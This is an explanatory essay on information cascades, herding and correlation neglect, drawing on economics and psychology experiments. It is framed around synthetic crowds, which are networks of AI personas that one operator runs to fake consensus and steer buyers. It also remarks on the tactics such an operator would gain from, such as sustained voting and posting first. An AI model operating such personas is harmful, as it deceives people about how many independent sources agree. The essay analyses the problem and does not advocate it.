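# How synthetic crowds of AI personas corrupt herding and information cascades

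## How following others turns into an information cascade

A shopper who wants an air purifier finds several hundred posts recommending the same one. She can't test it and doesn't know the people who posted, so she treats the number of recommendations as a reason to buy. This is usually sensible. If a fair share of those people own the purifier and would have complained about a bad one, their agreement is better evidence than anything on the box. But the posts could come from a synthetic crowd, which is a set of AI personas (accounts that an AI system runs and that pose as separate people) that one operator controls to make it look as if many people agree. In that case, the posts are evidence only that someone wants her to buy the purifier.

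Economists use the term social learning for drawing conclusions from what other people chose or said. They had a theory of how it fails long before one person could run a thousand AI personas. In that theory, real people who are all honest and good at reasoning can still follow one another to the wrong choice, and the choices of thousands can hold little more information than those of the first two or three. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, cites an example from transplant waiting lists, where patients refused good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

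### The model

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents the model from which much of the later work starts. In the purifier example, the purifier is either good or bad, and beforehand the two are equally likely. People decide one after another whether to buy. Each person has a private signal, which is whatever she knows about the purifier before she looks at what others did, such as a remark from a friend or what she learned from ten minutes with the specifications. The signal is either favourable or unfavourable, and it is right with probability p, somewhere between one half and one. Given the purifier's true quality, whether one person's signal is right doesn't affect the chance that anyone else's is.

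Each person sees all the earlier choices, in order, but not the signals behind them. Nobody gains from agreeing with the others. Each person buys if she thinks the purifier is more likely good than bad, and she knows that everyone ahead of her reasoned the same way.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in, becomes plain addition for anyone who works in log-odds. If P is the probability that the purifier is good, the odds are P/(1 − P), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio: zero at fifty-fifty, positive when "good" is likelier, negative when "bad" is. The rule is then

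new log-odds = old log-odds + log(probability of the evidence if good / probability of the evidence if bad).

A favourable signal turns up with probability p if the purifier is good and 1 − p if it is bad, so it adds log(p/(1 − p)). An unfavourable signal subtracts the same amount. Only the difference between the two counts matters: ten favourable and eight unfavourable signals leave a person exactly where two favourable ones would. (The adding is legitimate only because the signals are independent. Two posts that repeat one rumour are one signal, and someone who adds it twice has made an arithmetic mistake.)

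If p = 0.7, each signal moves the log-odds by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. One favourable signal raises the probability that the purifier is good from 50 to 70 percent, and a second raises it to 84.5 percent.

### Two purchases are enough

The model needs a rule for people who are indifferent between their options. *Observational Learning with Fake Agents* (Poojary and Berry, 2020) uses the example of a website that shows visitors what earlier buyers did. It assumes that indifferent people follow their own signal, which makes the arithmetic simplest.

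The first person has no earlier choices to observe, so she follows her own signal, and everyone after her can infer it from her choice. Suppose she buys. If the second person's signal is also favourable, he buys too. If it is unfavourable, the two signals cancel, so he follows his own under the tie-breaking rule and doesn't buy. Either way, the people after him can infer his signal from his choice.

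Now suppose both bought. The third person can infer two favourable signals, worth 1.69 together. If her own signal is unfavourable, it takes off 0.85, which still leaves 0.85 in favour of the purifier, so she buys. If her own signal is favourable, she also buys. Her choice no longer depends on her own signal, which is what defines an information cascade. The fourth person knows that the third would have bought either way, so he learns nothing from her purchase. He is in the same position she was in and buys regardless of his own signal, as does everyone after him.

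The table shows this for a line of people in which more have bought than declined. The public belief is what anyone could conclude from the visible choices alone.

| Purchases minus refusals | Public log-odds | Public belief that the purifier is good | Next person, if her signal is unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | does not buy |
| 1 | 0.85 | 70% | is torn, goes by her signal, does not buy |
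| 2 | 1.69 | 84.5% | buys anyway |
| 3 or more | 1.69 | 84.5% | buys anyway |

If the first two people disagree, their signals cancel and the third person chooses as though she were the first. The first two signals are both misleading with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both correct with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. In the remaining 42 percent of cases, the pair disagrees and the process begins again. The first cascade is therefore wrong with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 15.5 percent. A cascade starts after three or four choices on average, and the chance that ten people choose without starting one is a little over 1 percent.

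The same people would do much better by pooling what they knew. If 101 of them wrote down their private signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 13 times in a million. When the same 101 people choose one after another and watch each other, the majority ends up wrong about 15.5 percent of the time, and making the line longer does not help. A majority vote among just five people who had not seen each other's choices would be wrong 16.3 percent of the time, so a queue of a thousand buyers is only slightly more accurate than five independent opinions.

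In Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's model, people who are torn between buying and not buying toss a coin, which makes a wrong cascade more likely. Two purchases could then reflect two favourable signals, or one favourable signal and a coin toss that came up "buy", and people later in the line can't tell which. The probability of ending in the correct cascade becomes p(p + 1)/(2(1 − p + p²)), so at p = 0.7 the line ends in the wrong cascade 24.7 percent of the time. If people who are torn follow their own signal instead, that falls to 15.5 percent. Bikhchandani and colleagues make a similar point about overconfidence in the 2021 survey, where a second mover who slightly overrates his own signal helps everyone behind him.

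### Why information stops accumulating

A person's choice is informative only if they would have chosen differently on a different private signal. Once the public belief outweighs any single signal, nobody would, so later choices leave the public belief unchanged. People still have their own signals, but their choices no longer reveal them to others. *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (Krishnamurthy and Poor, 2013), which treats people who post ratings as a kind of sensor, describes the estimate at this stage as frozen.

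Each person in the line makes the best choice she can for herself, but in doing so she hides her own signal from everyone behind her. Banerjee (1992) arrived at the same idea independently in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and called this harm to others the herd externality. His best illustration, which he credits to an anonymous referee, has two restaurants side by side, with A slightly favoured beforehand, 51 percent to 49. Of 100 diners, 99 have signals that B is better, but the one whose signal favours A happens to arrive first and goes to A. The second diner's signal cancels hers, so the slight prior advantage decides it and he goes to A as well. Everyone else does the same, although the 100 signals together make it practically certain that B is better. Had the second diner followed his own signal, the third would have picked B and the rest would have followed.

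Banerjee's formal model replaces the restaurants with a continuum of options, numbered from 0 to 1. Exactly one option pays, and a near miss pays nothing. Some people receive a signal naming one option, which is either exactly right or pure noise, and they cannot tell which. When people can adjust their choices finely, small shifts usually reveal what they know, which can prevent herding. In this model, small shifts have no value, so each person either copies an earlier choice exactly or chooses independently. Herds form, and the chance that nobody finds the right option stays above some fixed positive level however large the population grows. Banerjee concludes that people who did not yet know their place in the order might all agree to keep the first few from seeing anyone else's choices.

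Most visible choices online are coarse (a purchase, a like, a share), and this is a large part of the problem. But adding one or two more options doesn't reliably fix it. In an example from the 2021 survey, the penalty grows with the square of the error, and people can also choose a midpoint between "good" and "bad". At p = 0.7, the first person does better by choosing the midpoint than by following her signal (an expected loss of 0.25 against 0.3). She therefore chooses the midpoint whatever her signal is, and so does everyone after her.

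### Herds, cascades and very strong signals

A herd is a run of people who all make the same choice, for whatever reason, and a cascade is one possible reason. If everyone in the line could see the earlier signals as well as the earlier choices, people would also end up choosing alike, but they would agree on the right answer because the evidence would keep accumulating. An onlooker who sees only the run of purchases can't tell this kind of herd from a cascade, because the difference lies in what the buyers would have done with different signals, which a count of purchases doesn't show.

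A herd can form, and be wrong, without a cascade starting. Smith and Sørensen (2000) analysed the model for signals of varying strength in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, and summed up part of the result in a 1996 draft: "Cascades might never arise, even though herds must." The outcome depends on whether there is a limit to how convincing a private signal can be. Signals with such a limit are called bounded. In the purifier example, no signal is worth more than 0.85, so once the public log-odds pass 0.85, they outweigh any private signal. With unbounded signals, however certain the crowd is, there is some chance, perhaps a tiny one, that the next person knows something strong enough to overturn its view.

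Two examples from the 2021 survey show the difference between bounded and unbounded signals. In both, each signal is a number s between 0 and 1. In the bounded example, the probability density of s is 1/2 + s if the purifier is good and 3/2 − s if it is bad, so even the most extreme signal shifts the odds by at most a factor of three. In the unbounded example, the densities are 2s and 2 − 2s. Their ratio is s/(1 − s), so a signal can shift the odds by an arbitrarily large factor in either direction.

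With unbounded signals, the public belief eventually converges on the truth. Every choice stays slightly informative, because anyone who followed the crowd could have received a signal strong enough to go against it. If signals are bounded, the crowd can settle permanently on the wrong choice. This can happen through a proper cascade or a limit cascade, in which each purchase carries less information than the one before and the total is never enough to correct the mistake.

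Convergence can be extremely slow, and for some distributions of signals the expected time until the last wrong choice is infinite. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that no data could distinguish a world where overwhelming signals are very rare from one where they do not exist. They also point out that the result fails if getting information takes even a little money or effort, because people stop looking once the crowd seems convincing enough. That seems the realistic case for a shopper who could read a laboratory report but has three hundred positive posts in front of her.

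### A little news can break a cascade

The same weakness makes cascades easy to dislodge. The belief behind a cascade rests on a lead of two, however long the line. Suppose a million people have bought the purifier, and then a magazine publishes an unfavourable test that is no more reliable than one shopper's private signal. The public log-odds drop from 1.69 to 0.85. For the next person with an unfavourable signal, the evidence is evenly balanced, so she follows her own signal and does not buy, and choices carry information again. In the version with coin tosses, even a test that is right only 57 percent of the time would end the cascade, because the original lead held less than two signals' worth of evidence.

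Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated in 1992 that when p = 0.75, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade 81 percent of the time without public signals, 86 percent with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and 98 percent with an average of ten.

If the magazine publishes a test before anyone has bought, and the test is right 71 percent of the time, the first shopper follows it even if her own signal disagrees. Everyone else does the same, so the whole line is right 71 percent of the time instead of the 84.5 percent it would reach without the test. A first buyer whom everyone knows to be slightly better informed than the rest has the same effect. The problem disappears once a cascade is under way, because people have already stopped revealing their signals.

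Real cases are harder to interpret. The 1992 paper cites a 1952 study of a New Mexico village, where the share of 84 growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent by 1949. The growers gave up the corn because, after eating it for a few seasons, they had decided it tasted worse. The drop looks like a cascade breaking, but the growers had much more evidence than the small piece of news that can break one.

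### Learning from others and fitting in

People also follow a crowd to be accepted, to escape punishment, or because they benefit from using what everyone else uses. These kinds of conformity become harder to reverse as the crowd grows, but a cascade stays fragile because the people who join it later add no new evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch regarded this fragility as what distinguishes cascades.

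Psychologists' names for the two motives come from a 1955 paper by Deutsch and Gerard, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence means taking what others say as evidence about reality, and normative influence means conforming to what they expect. Deutsch and Gerard had 101 students say which of three lines matched a fourth, an easy task devised by Solomon Asch, after other participants had agreed on answers that were often plainly wrong. Students who had not committed to an answer beforehand repeated the wrong one an average of 7.08 times out of 24 when they sat face to face with three confederates of the experimenters. The average was 5.92 when students sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons and saw the others' answers on lamps. It rose to 12.47 when the experimenters told students behind the partitions that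 they were a team and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets.

The answers shown by the lamps were no more reliable in the team condition, and copying a wrong answer hurt the team's chances, so information can hardly explain the doubling. Seven of the fifteen students in that condition mentioned, unprompted, feeling obliged to the others. The groups were small, with 13 to 15 students each, and some of the students behind partitions did not realise that they were anonymous. The 5.92 is still striking because an accomplice controlled the lamps, so the students were giving way to people who did not exist.

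Recent work finds much the same level of conformity. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's task with 210 people in Bern, each seated among five confederates. Participants gave the wrong answer 33 percent of the time, and 25 percent when correct answers earned money. On political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, 38 percent of answers conformed. Such questions have little or no correct answer for the others to know, so the wish to fit in probably explains more of the conformity there than it does with lines. The cascade model leaves out this motive. Its 15.5 percent covers only people whom the crowd has misled, so people who see that the crowd is wrong and join it anyway would add to that figure.

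## What people do in herding experiments

The cascade model assumes that people combine their own signal with other people's choices according to Bayes' rule. Drawing balls from urns is a good way to test this, because the experimenter knows exactly how strong each private signal is. *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) reports the experiment that many later ones copied. Two thirds of the balls in one urn are one colour, and two thirds of the balls in a second urn are the other colour. The experimenters choose one of the urns at random and don't say which. Each person in turn draws a ball that only she sees, announces a guess about the urn, and earns money if she is right. People later in the line know the earlier guesses but not which balls were drawn.

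Two matching guesses at the start should set off a cascade, as two purchases did with the purifier. Cascades did form in most of the rounds where the early guesses allowed one, but the lines were only six people long, and some people didn't follow the cascade. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues later ran longer lines for *Self-correcting Information Cascades* (2007). They found that people whose ball contradicted a cascade went against it more than 25 percent of the time, compared with nearly 5 percent for people whose ball agreed with it. Carelessness would affect both groups about equally, so most of the people in the first group who went against the cascade must have trusted their own ball over the crowd.

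Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this kind. He used how often each choice had turned out right to identify the situations in which people would have earned more by following others than by following their own signal. In most of these situations people made the wrong choice, and they earned 53 percent of what they could have, hardly better than guessing at random. The average person gave up her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong passed two to one, although doing so raises expected earnings as soon as the odds pass one to one.

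Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2013), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, objected to its payoff calculations. The paper had estimated the accuracy of the signals and the prior odds from the data, although the experimenters had told the participants both, and errors in those estimates can make sensible people look irrational. With the true values, people still departed from rational expectations, so the direction of the paper's result is more secure than its exact figures. Both studies are consistent with cascades, which do eventually emerge in the laboratory, but people join them only when following pays well.

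In *Do we follow others when we should outside the lab?*, Stone and Zafar found a similar pattern among sports journalists. More than 60 of them vote each week on the 25 best American college football teams, and they can see the combined ranking before they revise their own. The journalists learned from one another, but they gave the combined ranking less weight than it deserved.

### Herds that break and form again

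Goeree and colleagues had students at Caltech and UCLA guess in lines of 20 or 40, and paid them a dollar for each correct guess and ten cents for each wrong one. According to the model, nearly every line should settle into one cascade and stay there. Only 17 of the 206 lines of 20 and 8 of the 116 lines of 40 did so. They counted a cascade from the point where one urn led by two guesses, so strictly speaking they were counting herds. In the lines of 40 with the more accurate signals, 53 percent had an unbroken cascade after six people, close to the 64 percent in Anderson and Holt's data. The share fell to 32 percent after twenty people and 13 percent after forty. The short lines in the first experiment had made cascades look much more durable than they are.

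In a typical line, cascades broke and re-formed several times. People who broke a cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it 84 percent of the time, so the next person could learn from the break, and choices began to reveal signals again. These breaks helped lines move toward the correct urn, though slowly. When a wrong cascade broke, a correct one replaced it in a little over 21 percent of cases, and the rest re-formed around the same wrong urn. When a correct cascade broke, a wrong one replaced it in less than 6 percent of cases.

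To explain the pattern, Goeree and colleagues assume that people make mistakes, that they make a mistake more often when they expect to lose less by it, and that everyone takes this into account. Someone whose own ball is evidence against the crowd's choice expects to lose less by going against it, so she does it more often. The public belief then converges on the truth as the line grows, as it does with unbounded signals. Their estimates suggest that people give too little weight to the public belief compared with their own ball, which speeds up learning.

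The accuracy of the signals made a large difference to how often cascades formed and lasted. Suppose one urn leads by two guesses and the next person draws a ball that favours the other urn. Her ball cancels one of those guesses, which leaves one signal in the crowd's favour, as in the purifier example. The table shows the odds she then faces and the number of lines of 20 in which a cascade formed and never broke.

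| Chance that a signal is right | Odds that the crowd is right, for someone with a contrary ball | Lines of 20 with an unbroken cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 1.25 to 1 | 5 of 116 |
| 2/3 | 2 to 1 | 12 of 90 |
| 3/4 | 3 to 1 | 28 of 30 |

The last row comes from a single extra session, so the 28 may partly reflect that particular group. Still, the jump comes where we would expect it from Weizsäcker's two-to-one threshold. People do follow a crowd without exception when they believe that each person in it knows a good deal. This puts the shopper with the several hundred purifier posts at risk, because a synthetic crowd can present all its personas as experienced owners.

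### What download counts did to a music market

In the urn experiments, everyone has a signal and knows how good it is. A visitor to a website often has nothing of the kind until she has spent time or money on the product. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), studied this case with a music website that became known as the Music Lab. The 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers, saw a menu of 48 songs by obscure bands. They could play a song, rate it and download it free of charge. (To check that the bands really were obscure, the researchers asked about three similar bands and one that they had invented, Peter on Fire. About 14 percent of participants said they had heard of Peter on Fire, more than for two of the three real bands.)

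A fifth of the participants were placed in an independent world, where they saw only the names of bands and songs. The rest were placed at random in one of eight parallel worlds, where they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. The eight worlds had the same songs and the same kind of visitor, so a song's quality could not explain why it did well in one and badly in another. A song's share of downloads in the independent world was the measure of its quality.

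In the first of two experiments, visitors saw the songs in a grid, randomly ordered for each visitor, with the download counts beside them. In the second, they saw the songs in a single column, ranked from most to least downloaded. In both experiments, inequality of success (the Gini coefficient, which is zero when every song has the same share) was higher in all eight worlds than in the independent one. Unpredictability, the average difference in a song's share between two worlds, was also higher. The counts alone raised both measures, and the ranked list raised them further. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

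The ranked list made popularity more noticeable and also put the popular songs where people look first. Half the participants played no more than one song, so position alone could account for much of the extra effect. The two experiments also had different participants (36 percent were female in the first and 74 percent in the second), so the comparison between them is weaker than the comparisons within each. The basic finding is secure, and researchers have since repeated the experiment with language models as the listeners.

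The download counts in the Music Lab were genuine, and the researchers guarded against bands inflating their own numbers. They let each participant add only one download to a song's count and excluded anyone whom a band had told about the experiment.

### Planting a false signal

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, used the same kind of market, with 12,207 participants, to test the effect of false download counts. In two worlds, they let real downloads build up for a while and then inverted the ranking. The most popular song swapped counts and positions with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on through all 24 pairs. Later visitors saw the inverted counts, and their own downloads added to them.

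For most songs the false popularity became real, as songs that the inversion had promoted attracted more downloads than they otherwise would have. The very best songs recovered in the long run. Across the market, however, popularity tracked appeal less closely than before, and people downloaded fewer songs in total. The drop in downloads would make sense if most people try only one or two songs and a false ranking sends them to less appealing ones.

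Van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed the same data in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* and reached a more optimistic conclusion. The inversion had favoured the worse song in 20 of the 24 pairs, and in all 20 the better song gained ground afterwards. The original favourite had to start again from the bottom of a long list, yet among the second half of later visitors it beat the song that had taken its place, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. These results are consistent with the original ones, because a false lead can shrink from the first day and still bring the worse song many extra downloads. The experiment ended while the correction was still under way, so nobody knows how far it would have gone.

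A much smaller intervention, such as a single vote, can also cause herding. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly gave new comments on a large news site similar to Reddit one up-vote, one down-vote or no vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with a planted up-vote was 32 percent more likely to vote it up than if it had been left alone, and the comment's final rating was 25 percent higher on average. A planted down-vote led to more down-votes, but it also led other people to vote the comment up to compensate, and over time the two effects cancelled out.

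At least part of the 25 percent effect was a change of opinion, because the same groups of users cast a larger share of their votes as up-votes. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a post on his own site, reports that planted up-votes and down-votes both brought more people to vote. He and his co-authors found little sign that the planted votes attracted a different kind of person, such as people who like to approve of things. These users could read the comment and judge it for themselves, whereas the Music Lab visitors used the counts partly to decide what to play.

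Planted up-votes led to herding in the politics, business, and culture and society categories, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news. Nobody has explained this difference well. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, suggested that the asymmetry between up-votes and down-votes might exist only because the site's users were generous with up-votes anyway. If the asymmetry does hold elsewhere, planted praise will last longer than planted abuse, which helps an operator with a product to sell.

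Songs and comments are free, but *Culling the Herd* (Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and colleagues, 2016) studied a large telecommunications company's video service, where people paid for films. For 24 weeks the service had a menu of the 15 most popular recent films, ranked by "likes" and priced from $1.30 to $5.20. In some weeks, chosen mostly at random, the company swapped the positions and like counts of several films. It also moved some films into the menu from the general catalogue and moved others out. During the experiment 22,043 subscribers rented from this menu.

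Moving a film up one place raised its weekly rentals by about 4 percent on average. The gain was 4.7 percent among premium subscribers, who could see the likes, and 1.6 percent among standard subscribers, who saw the order without the likes. The gap suggests that the number of likes mattered as well as the position, although standard subscribers also had to press a button ten times to reach the menu. Getting a film into the menu had a much larger effect, raising its rentals by premium subscribers about sevenfold. Fake likes therefore help a film most when they get it into the menu.

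Viewers gave a promoted film 33 percent fewer new likes than a film that belonged in that place, and a demoted film 30 percent more, so over time both would have drifted back to their original positions. Sales returned to their expected level in about four weeks. But the company restored the true order at the end of every false week, so that figure measures only how long the effects of a false ranking last after someone has removed it.

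People were less influenced by a film's place on the menu when they had outside knowledge. Moving a film one place had 84 percent less effect for the quarter of films with the most votes on IMDb than for the rest. Godinho de Matos and colleagues suggest that their results may have differed from the earlier ones because viewers had heard of these films before they saw the menu, while hardly anyone had heard of the bands in the earlier experiments.

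Falsely swapping two films' positions in the menu also raised their combined revenue by about 23 percent and lowered the number of likes per rental by about 16 percent, so people paid for more films but liked them less. But in the inverted music market, downloads fell. This may be because Music Lab visitors heard a song before deciding whether to download it, while film viewers paid first. Most shopping is like the film market in that buyers pay before they try the product, and the owner of a bad air purifier may not notice the problem for months.

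### When dissenters pull a false leader back

Van de Rijt argues that a worse option, A, can keep its share x of the votes only if the next person chooses it with a probability of at least x. Suppose 95 percent of earlier votes are for A, and the next person would choose it 15 percent of the time on her own but 55 percent of the time after seeing those votes. The crowd has influenced her, but A's share still falls. The next people see a smaller lead and resist it more easily.

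Van de Rijt argues that Asch's line-matching studies, usually cited as evidence of conformity, suggest that an error would die out in a line of real people. Participants facing a unanimous group gave the wrong answer 37 percent of the time, which is less than half, and the rate fell to 9 percent when one other person gave the right answer. Errors also became less common in his reanalysis of the urn data from Goeree and colleagues. When about 90 percent of earlier guesses were wrong, 77 percent of the next ones were wrong, and when 64 percent were wrong, 57 percent of the next ones were. In the Music Lab worlds that showed true download counts, popularity moved closer to quality between the first and second halves of the downloads in 15 cases out of 16.

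Most of those studies stopped early, so van de Rijt ran a longer one with 5,068 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay and where, he notes, some workers are bots. Participants answered seven questions with two options each, on topics such as wallpaper, music and fictional election candidates. When they saw no vote counts, between 31 and 41 percent chose the less popular option. Van de Rijt gave that option a false lead of 100 to 138 votes against 7 to 9, a share of about 93 percent. The first 100 people to see the counts chose it about half the time. Support then fell, and in all seven cases the other option ended up in the lead.

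A little algebra shows what this kind of correction depends on. Say that a fraction b of people would choose A if they saw no counts, and that each person gives a weight w to the crowd, somewhere between 0 and 1. Then

chance that the next person chooses A = (1 − w) × b + w × x.

Under this rule the share always drifts back towards b, however large the false start, as long as w is less than 1. The drift is slower when w is higher, because the gap between x and b shrinks in proportion to n^−(1 − w), where n is the number of votes so far, including the planted ones. Suppose b is 15 percent and 100 planted votes put A at 95 percent. A then loses its majority after about 420 real votes if w = 0.5, and after about 6,100 if w = 0.8. In van de Rijt's own experiment, the first 100 answers imply a w of a little under a quarter, so the correction was bound to be quick. Real people won't follow a straight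 line like this (Asch's participants were much more sensitive near unanimity), but the speed of the correction should still depend on w.

The correction also requires people to have the better option in front of them. In another version of the experiment, with 550 people, van de Rijt showed each participant only the options that two randomly chosen earlier participants had picked. If both had picked A, the computer recorded a vote for A without asking. At a starting share of 93 percent for one option, only about 13 people in 100 would get a choice. In two of the seven questions, the worse option kept its majority, with 54 and 55 percent of the choices, against 40 and 31 percent among people who saw no counts. This design is extreme, but a feed that mostly shows people what is already popular also limits their choices to some extent. Van de Rijt concludes that inferior things usually stay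 popular because something keeps people from trying the alternatives, and that the urge to imitate is too weak to keep them popular by itself. He also mentions punishment for dissent, and products that are worth more the more people use them.

He defines the better option as the one that more people choose when they decide alone. That definition works for songs and wallpaper, but on a question of fact that most people initially get wrong, the same process would pull the crowd back to the error.

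### From a planted vote to a sustained campaign

People stick to their own signal in the urn experiments but follow strangers' clicks in the popularity experiments. The strength of the private signal accounts for much of the difference. A ball from an urn gives a definite answer, and people overrate it. With a list of 48 unknown songs, they have almost no private signal, so even a modest respect for the crowd decides what they play. Both behaviours appeared in a wine tasting that van de Rijt reanalysed, where participants saw fake ratings from four earlier tasters before giving their own. When two of the glasses held the same wine, 66 percent sided with the fake ratings, counting ties as half. When the fake ratings favoured a glass that the experimenters had spoiled with vinegar, 17 percent did.

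So false popularity is most effective for things that people cannot easily check, which includes most claims about health, politics or the durability of household appliances. Adding more of it does not always increase the effect much, though. In a field experiment, van de Rijt and others donated to new projects on the fundraising site Kickstarter. Projects given four donations went on to attract about eight times as many further donations as projects given none, but only 1.9 times as many as projects given one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The extra donations did not lead more projects to reach their funding goal.

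In all of these experiments, someone planted a signal and then left the crowd alone, or even removed the signal. The planted votes made up less and less of the total, and dissenters had time to catch up. From this van de Rijt infers that a powerful actor cannot create lasting agreement by announcing a false lead and waiting, although the actor may well profit while the lead lasts. An operator with a synthetic crowd has no reason to stop after the first vote. In the rule above, with b = 15 percent and w = 0.5, suppose the operator keeps casting 30 percent of all new votes. A's share then settles at 54 percent, because the operator's votes keep offsetting those of the dissenters. About 35 percent of real people choose A, more than twice as many as would on their own.

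Researchers in these experiments also planted little more than numbers. A synthetic crowd can add reasons and invented experience, and it can argue against the lone honest dissenter, whose presence greatly reduced conformity in Asch's studies. But it might also have less effect than the planted votes and ratings, because participants had little cause to suspect those were false, while people who expect fakes may discount what they see. How much they should discount a number depends on how many separate sources produced it, and people tend to misjudge that even when every source is real.

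## When agreement is evidence and when it repeats one source

Suppose a thousand honest people recommend the air purifier, and all of them took their opinion from the same video review. The shopper would learn little more from their posts than from the video. If each of them had instead run the purifier at home for a month and measured the dust, their recommendations would be close to proof. Most real crowds fall somewhere between these two cases. The effective number of sources measures where a crowd falls, by counting how many fully independent sources would provide as much information as the crowd does.

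### Counting sources rather than voices

Suppose n people each estimate what share of the dust in a room the purifier removes. All the estimates are equally reliable, with errors of variance σ², and any two people's errors have the same correlation, ρ. At ρ = 0, one person's error gives no hint of anyone else's. At ρ = 1, everyone makes the same error. The average of the n estimates has the variance

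σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n,

while the average of m independent estimates has the variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number of sources = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Voices | Worth, if ρ = 0.01 | Worth, if ρ = 0.1 | Worth, if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

The result never exceeds 1/ρ, so a crowd near that ceiling gains almost nothing from more voices. Even a small ρ matters when the crowd is large. For a thousand voices to count as 500 independent ones, ρ would have to be about 0.001.

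The correlation ρ in the formula is between people's errors, not their opinions. A thousand people who name Paris as the capital of France agree perfectly, but their agreement is no reason to count them as one source. So the shopper can't work out ρ from how strongly a crowd agrees. She needs to know where people got their information, or how often they have been wrong together on questions with known answers.

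Researchers can check this for AI models by giving them all the same questions and comparing their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten AI judges (five small models, each prompted in two ways) pick the better of two answers in 1,133 cases where the right choice was known. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from competing companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time on 400 cases, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.41 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses the same measure, which it calls the Kish effective sample size. It reports that nine AI judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes and that adding judges beyond the fifth brought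 almost no benefit.

A high effective number doesn't make a crowd accurate. A majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3 percent of the time. A panel of eleven that included them was equivalent to 3.83 independent judges but was right only 91.5 percent of the time, because several of its members were much weaker. The formula also covers only errors that scatter around the truth. If some voices would back the purifier no matter how bad it was, averaging in more of them doesn't help.

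The formula also gives every voice the same weight. Suppose 990 of a thousand posters repeat one video and the other ten each tested the purifier themselves. The plain average carries barely more information than one source, because the copies outweigh the other posts. A reader who could tell which posts were copies would count the video once and have eleven sources. Most of the loss therefore comes from not knowing who copied whom.

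### Why people count voices anyway

Even people who know exactly how their sources overlap often fail to correct for it. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, which means counting voices that share a source as separate evidence. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for it by asking people to estimate an unknown number. Four computers each drew a noisy signal of the number. Participants saw the first computer's signal and three reports from intermediaries. In one condition, each intermediary passed on one of the other three signals. In the other, each averaged that signal with the first computer's and reported the result. Participants could undo the averaging by doubling a report and subtracting the first signal.

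In one round of a follow-up version, the four signals were 810, −822, −99 and 409, which average 74.5. Participants who saw them gave a median estimate of 75. The other group saw 810, −6, 355.5 and 609.5, because every report incorporated the 810. Those four numbers average 442.25, and the group's median estimate was 208.5, well above the right answer.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0, for correcting fully for overlap between reports, to 1, for averaging what they saw. In the main experiment, with 47 people in each condition, the median score was 0.68 when the reports overlapped and 0.05 when they did not. Tripling the stakes lowered the median for overlapping reports only to 0.65, and people did not improve over ten rounds. A statistical model that sorted participants into two types found that about 17 percent corrected almost completely and the rest corrected very little.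 In a simpler version of the task, the median score fell to zero, so many people can avoid the mistake when the overlap is easy to see.

In ordinary life the overlap is harder to see, because nobody tells a shopper which buyers copied which. Eyster and Rabin (2010) modeled naive herding, in which each person in a line assumes that everyone ahead of her acted only on a private signal. If 100 diners in a row choose restaurant A, a rational observer infers only the two signals that started the cascade, while a naive observer infers 100 and is almost certain that A is better.

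Naive herding can go wrong even where rational people would always find the truth. Suppose each person announces exactly how confident she is, which reveals everything she knows. A rational listener uses only the latest announcement, because it already includes everything before it, but a naive listener adds up all of them. The second announcement contains the first person's signal, so the third person counts that signal twice, the fourth counts it four times and the tenth counts it 256 times. If the first few signals are misleading, later ones may never outweigh them. In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, people became fully confident of the wrong answer 11 percent of the time. Naive followers can even do worse, on average, than if they had seen nobody else's choices, which never happens to rational followers.

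Eyster and Rabin argue that this mistake is compatible with the one in the urn experiments, where people trusted the crowd too little. Someone can give the crowd too little weight overall and still give far too much of that weight to whoever spoke first. They present the model as a deliberate simplification and don't expect it to fit experimental data closely. If people do tend to overweight early speakers, though, an operator gains most by posting before the real buyers arrive.

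### The illusion of consensus

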